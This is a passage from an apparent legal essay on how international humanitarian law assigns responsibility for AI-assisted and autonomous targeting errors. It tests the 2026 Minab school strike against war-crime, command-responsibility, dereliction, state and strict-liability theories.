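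In the commander's defence, every large campaign produces a predictable number of mistakes, including one that relies on informants, and Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should wrongly flag more civilians than people do. A policy is unlawful if the army left out a feasible check that would have caught many of these mistakes, but not merely because they were predictable. Wolf adds that an extremely high error rate may make the attacks indiscriminate if reviewers do not correct it, but no treaty sets a threshold.

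A court therefore has to judge both the strike and the policy. The officer who approves a strike is responsible for what he could have learned about that target, and the people who choose the threshold and the review time are responsible for the errors they could have foreseen and prevented. Article 57 supports this division because it binds those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. In 1948 the judges treated months of burning in Finnmark as a single decision. A court reviewing the use of a targeting system could make the opposite mistake and divide one policy into thousands of decisions that are each excusable.

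The Israeli military says its rules require an individual assessment of every strike and forbid strikes by category. If officers followed those rules, analysts would have investigated each flag before anyone treated it as a target, and the calculation does not describe what happened in Gaza.

### Autonomous weapons and the decision to deploy

Often nobody approves each target an autonomous weapon strikes. When the commander activates it, he may not know which vehicle it will hit, so a court has to judge his decision to deploy it by what he could have known about the weapon and the area when he activated it. Blanchard and Bruun point to limits on target types, area and duration, and to controls that let an operator intervene.

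Suppose a commander sends a weapon that selects its own targets to attack armoured vehicles along a road for two hours, and after ninety minutes it destroys a bus. He is not to blame merely because the weapon hit a bus. A court would ask whether buses normally used the road, whether tests had shown that the weapon confused them with armoured vehicles, and whether a one-hour attack would have been enough. If he could still watch the weapon and recall it, his duty to call off a mistaken attack continued after the launch.

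Lawyers disagree about how much a commander can be expected to foresee. Under command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. In *AI Enabled Weapons*, Jenks and Roff argue that no commander can meet the doctrine's "should have known" standard when autonomous systems carry out various tasks across a mission. They would ask instead whether the commander acted reasonably, and would train officers widely enough for his peers to judge that. They would hold the officials who reviewed and approved the weapon criminally liable in his place if the violation was foreseeable at that time.

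The opposing view is that a commander answers for choosing to use the weapon. The Defense Innovation Board, whose AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, described that choice as voluntary, intentional and informed. Jenks, in the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, doubts that the choice would be informed. Some weapons could learn new targets after their legal review, and an enemy could trick them into learning the wrong ones. Other people have also decided how much risk the weapon will take, and the commander might have chosen a different level.

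Jenks and Roff are right that no commander can predict everything such a weapon will do, but the law need only require him to know how it performed in tests and in what conditions it fails. If nobody can tell him, a reasonable commander would not release it near civilians. Their proposal is more convincing where officials knew of a fault and approved the weapon anyway, because a commander who trusted the approval had good reason for his mistake.

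Jenks also imagines a human crew and an AI-enabled weapon that each mistake a school for a command post, and asks whether the same error could be reasonable in one case and unreasonable in the other. A machine cannot be reasonable or unreasonable, so the question has to be about the commander who relied on it. The two errors differ mainly in what the commander can learn from them. One crew's mistake is weak evidence about other crews, but every copy of the same software is likely to repeat an error in the same conditions. The commander therefore has much less excuse for sending out another copy unchanged after the first error.

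### Whether AI weakens or sharpens the test

The reasonable commander test assumes that a person is exercising judgement. Dorsey and Bo (2025) question that assumption in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice, they argue that armies increasingly use decision-support systems to identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Speed, system errors and cognitive bias then distort the oversight that should catch mistakes. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) adds that people often dismiss these systems' errors as non-critical because they presume that a human will correct them.

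Dorsey is also concerned about numbers used in place of judgement, such as the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a more senior officer. An officer with a limit of ten may come to think of nine deaths as acceptable, although the limit only determines who must approve the strike. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that relying too heavily on computational models could make civilian harm seem normal.

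If Dorsey and Bo are right, the test could weaken, because it compares a commander with his peers. Once most officers approve flags in 20 seconds, a commander who does the same looks typical. A court does not have to accept typical conduct as reasonable, but it would need evidence from outside the profession to find it unreasonable.

In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) expects AI to make the law more objective. He regards the reasonable commander test as relatively subjective and notes that it leaves officers wide discretion. Software needs precise parameters, so an army that uses it has to define doubt, excessive harm and feasible precautions. Vestner thinks these definitions will gradually make the law itself clearer.

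His argument is strongest on evidence. A threshold of 90% is a choice someone made and recorded, so a court can ask why it was not 95%. But an exact threshold may still be too low, and no parameter can settle how many civilian lives a military gain is worth. Vestner and Dorsey could both be right, since an army can have more exact rules and officers who think less when applying them. If its software also logs which records each officer opened and for how long, a court could at least see whether he had exercised any judgement of his own.

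## Who can be held responsible: the Minab school strike tested against each form of liability

A responsibility gap exists when people suffer serious harm but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. Each person's mistake may be excusable even though the system as a whole failed. This can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign thought the crew should not be held responsible for a target others had chosen, and that senior leaders should not face criminal charges for acting on another agency's wrong information. Both conclusions are reasonable, but no court tried anyone for the bombing.

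AI can add to the excuses for a targeting error, because an analyst may trust a database, an officer may trust software that draws on it, and a commander may trust the officer. The American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how each form of liability applies to this kind of successive reliance, although AI's role in the strike is disputed.

### The strike and the evidence

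The strike came on the first morning of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Saturday, which is a school day there. According to Joseph Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (Just Security, 2026), the building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly took their coordinates from that listing without checking recent imagery.

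The correct information was easy to find. Akshaya Kumar of Human Rights Watch, in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026), reports that satellite pictures show the dividing wall was built between February and September 2016. The school's website showed girls in uniform.

By Orenstein's account, three Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted two hits on the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

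Nobody has made a final count of the dead. The UN mission gives at least 156 and Orenstein at least 165. Iranian state media reported 168, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story published by Gulf News. Iranian officials gave at least 175, a figure repeated in a statement published by Just Security from more than 100 US-based legal experts.

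In March the White House said that the Defense Department would release a full report (Amnesty International USA). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November (Newsweek, November 2026, "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI"). The public therefore depends on leaks to learn what the officers knew. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, considers the law unsuited to giving the public the quick legal clarity it wants after such attacks. A legal test that depends on what an attacker knew will be slow to apply when the attacker's government holds the evidence.

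Early accounts played down the role of AI. In March 2026, Marta Bo wrote in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that American forces had used Maven, a targeting system running Anthropic's model Claude, in the wider campaign. But she thought it unlikely that Claude was the main cause of this error. Later press reports, summarised by Newsweek, cite US officials who blame over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026).

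These accounts may be compatible. Orenstein suggests that if Maven took in the old listing unchecked, it may have given an existing error a "false aura of analytical confidence". Bo adds that such platforms can flag old data and prompt users to verify it. If officers failed to set up those functions, she considers that itself a failure to take feasible precautions.

### The war crime of attacking civilians

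Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, which makes intentional attacks on civilians or civilian objects a crime. The International Criminal Court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral. Lawyers still use the Statute as a standard.

Orenstein finds no such crime on the facts known in March, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school. Bo argues that a gross failure to verify is not itself a war crime but can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers the failures at Minab so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the targeteers either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

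Bo's principle is sound, but intent seems unlikely here. Officers who knew that the building was a school had no evident military reason to hit it, and neglect explains the strike well enough. Recklessness is more plausible, though it requires that somebody was aware of the risk. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), cites a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their target intelligence was outdated. This came out months after Orenstein wrote. It would be strong evidence of recklessness if a commander read a warning about this particular building, but clicking past a general notice attached to thousands of records might show only carelessness, unless he understood what the notices implied.

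Even proof of recklessness might not be enough to convict. The Rome Statute's general rule excludes it, but the ICTY accepted it in Galić. Kumar also cites the tribunal's 1998 Delalić judgment in support of recklessness, along with the Red Cross study of customary law, which counts reckless acts as wilful. The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. A reckless officer could therefore be guilty under the law the ICTY applied but not under American military law.

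In findings published on 17 September, the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The White House rejected the report. Gabor Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), thinks the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case".

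Rona's criticism is fair, at least on guilt. A court would have to find that a particular person was reckless, but the quoted finding attributes recklessness to a country. The choice of crime is also awkward, because an indiscriminate attack is normally one not aimed at a specific military objective, and these missiles hit the building the planners had selected. Calling the attack indiscriminate because nobody checked what the building was stretches the term, and the Rome Statute lists no separate crime of that name. In fairness to the mission, the United States did not answer its requests for information. The mission also applied a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court, and it cannot bring cases itself, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes.

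The Rendulic rule does not block this charge, because the satellite images, the website and the reported warnings all existed before the attack. The officers' main protection is the mental element of the crime, because a careless but sincere officer would not meet it even if the law allowed hindsight.

The rule also applies separately to each decision. If anyone saw the result of the first missile and could still have stopped the next, a court could consider what that person had seen. Orenstein says investigators must establish whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts or whether the whole sequence was programmed in advance.

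### Command responsibility

Under command responsibility, a commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes he never ordered, but Orenstein thinks a case on this basis is unlikely to succeed. He writes that Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a commander to have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. That is the test in Article 28(b), which covers civilian superiors. Under Article 28(a), it is enough that a military commander "should have known" of the crimes, given the circumstances at the time. A general at Central Command would therefore face a stricter standard than Orenstein describes. The civilian Secretary of Defense would probably come under the more lenient test in Article 28(b), unless a court found that he was effectively acting as a military commander.

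Orenstein's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. Article 28 applies only if subordinates committed a crime within the ICC's jurisdiction, and a violation of IHL is not enough. If the targeting staff sincerely mistook the school for a naval building, they committed no such crime, and no superior, including the general, can be liable under Article 28 for failing to prevent or punish one. The general's negligence, such as failing to notice that his officers were routinely ignoring warnings, would matter only if a court found that someone on the staff had committed such a crime.

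Scharf and Bazzy propose extending command responsibility to AI systems by treating them as a commander's "digital subordinates", so that he would answer for them roughly as he does for his troops. Alessandra Spadaro argues against this in *A Weapon Is No Subordinate* (2023). Her argument is stronger, because command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and software cannot commit a crime without a mental element. A commander cannot punish software either. He is better understood as the user of a weapon, who answers for his own decision to rely on it.

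Under the proposal, a commander should supervise a system after deploying it and withdraw it if it fails. This is useful, but the duty to take feasible precautions already requires it. The idea would also add little at Minab, since people apparently compiled the listing and approved the target.

Article 28(a) rules out hindsight by referring to "the circumstances at the time", but a general who should have known about subordinates' crimes can still be liable. The obstacle at Minab is the lack of an underlying crime by subordinates, which Article 28(a) requires.

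### Dereliction of duty

Orenstein thinks the most realistic basis for a prosecution is Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. A service member is guilty of dereliction if he had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecution need not prove that he meant to hit a school. The duty comes from American doctrine, which requires targeting officers to confirm that their data is current and forbids them to accept an inherited listing without checking it.

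The Rendulic rule does not block this charge either, because negligence depends on what the accused did with the information and time he had. A targeting officer might cite his workload, since Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek. But the school was a fixed building, its listing had been wrong for about ten years, and the United States and its ally had chosen the day the war began. Lack of time is a poor excuse for the people who maintained the data, though it may be a better one for an officer who received a long list the night before.

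Dereliction still covers only part of the failure. It applies only to uniformed personnel, not to a civilian intelligence analyst or a contractor who configured the software. Prosecutors must also tie the failure to a particular person, who could easily be a junior officer who left one record unchanged. Orenstein himself regards the failure as systemic, and notes that a legal adviser who reviewed the target using the same outdated listing would not have found the mistake.

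The American record gives little reason to expect many trials. Kumar cites the 2015 US attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military admitted that some personnel had broken the rules, imposed minor discipline and said that it typically reserves the term "war crimes" for intentional acts. Kumar also cites the military lawyers Geoffrey Corn and Rachel VanLandingham, who complain that the US military understates the wrong of killing a prisoner by prosecuting it as ordinary murder. A conviction for dereliction at Minab would understate the wrong much further, because it would treat the deaths of more than 150 people as a failure to do one's job properly.

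### State responsibility

A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not any soldier is guilty. This principle is in Article 3 of the 1907 Hague Convention, whose annexed regulations were used at Rendulic's trial. State responsibility suits Minab better than any criminal charge because a court can add together failures by different agencies. Orenstein finds it difficult to reconcile the strike with the duty to verify targets, and according to the experts' statement in Just Security, the strike likely violated IHL. Kumar writes that a state responsible for such a violation owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation.

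The Rendulic rule can matter here, since many lawyers think that a reasonable mistake does not violate IHL at all. But the United States would have to show that the mistake was reasonable for the state as a whole. A Central Command officer may never have heard of an analyst's doubts, but both worked for the same government, which also had the satellites. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, poor judgement alone does not breach the duty to take precautions, even when the mistake kills civilians. That is a reasonable defence for one officer who misread an image, but it does not excuse a government that left a fixed target unchecked for years.

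State responsibility can also cover decisions made long before the attack. According to Kumar, ProPublica found that the Pentagon under Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled 90% of its teams for reducing civilian harm. It is unproven whether this contributed to the strike. If it did, the officials who made that decision had months to consider the consequences and cannot use the confusion of battle as an excuse.

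Enforcement is the weak point because the victims' families have no obvious international court to turn to, and the US Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country. The US government usually offers voluntary payments without admitting fault. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, it paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later $28 million for the building, but China had far more leverage than the parents in Minab.

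Magdalena Pacholska's *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023) argues that existing law already makes a state responsible for its autonomous weapons through the commander who authorises their use. For a fully autonomous weapon that can change its own operating rules, she proposes treating the weapon as an agent of the state, much like a soldier. The state would then be responsible for what the weapon did even if the commander had acted properly. However, several rules of IHL depend on what an attacker expected. Because a weapon has no expectations, a court would have to ask instead what its sensors could have detected, or what the state knew about its faults. The proposal is useful for weapons of that kind, but it would change nothing at Minab, because existing law is enough to attribute an American missile to the United States.

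### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a state would pay for the harm its weapons caused without anyone having to prove fault. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) laid some of the groundwork by proposing that states pay compensation when autonomous weapons cause serious violations that no person intended. States have accepted liability without fault for satellites. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage it does on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris over the Canadian north.

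The Rendulic rule would not block such a claim, because the court would not be judging anyone's decision. The claim would help the families in Minab considerably. They can prove that a Tomahawk hit a school, but as long as the Pentagon keeps its findings secret, they cannot prove who ignored which warning. An army that had to pay for every mistaken strike would also have a financial reason to keep its target lists current.

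There are serious objections to this liability. No treaty imposes it for attacks in war, and states that ratified Additional Protocol I only with a declaration that commanders must be judged on the information they had at the time are unlikely to accept liability that ignores what they knew. A rich state might also treat payment as a fee for carelessness, and the $5,000 Germany paid for each death at Kunduz would hardly deter anyone. If the scheme covered every civilian death, states would have to pay for attacks that IHL permits, including some in which the enemy had hidden among civilians. Limiting it to strikes that hit a civilian object by mistake would avoid most of this problem, but it would give governments a motive to insist that the target was military.

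A compensation scheme limited to AI errors would be worse. The family of a child killed because of an old database entry deserves compensation just as much if no software processed the entry. The Minab families would also have to prove that Maven played a part. Officials quoted in the press disagree about whether it did, and the government would have an incentive to deny it. Suing the manufacturer would raise the same problem of proof, and American courts often protect contractors from liability for equipment built to government specifications.

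Strict liability is defensible only as a duty on states to pay compensation. If it applied to criminal guilt, courts would convict commanders for errors nobody could have avoided, which is the injustice the Rendulic rule exists to prevent. States should pay compensation for every mistaken strike on civilians, whether or not a machine helped choose the target.
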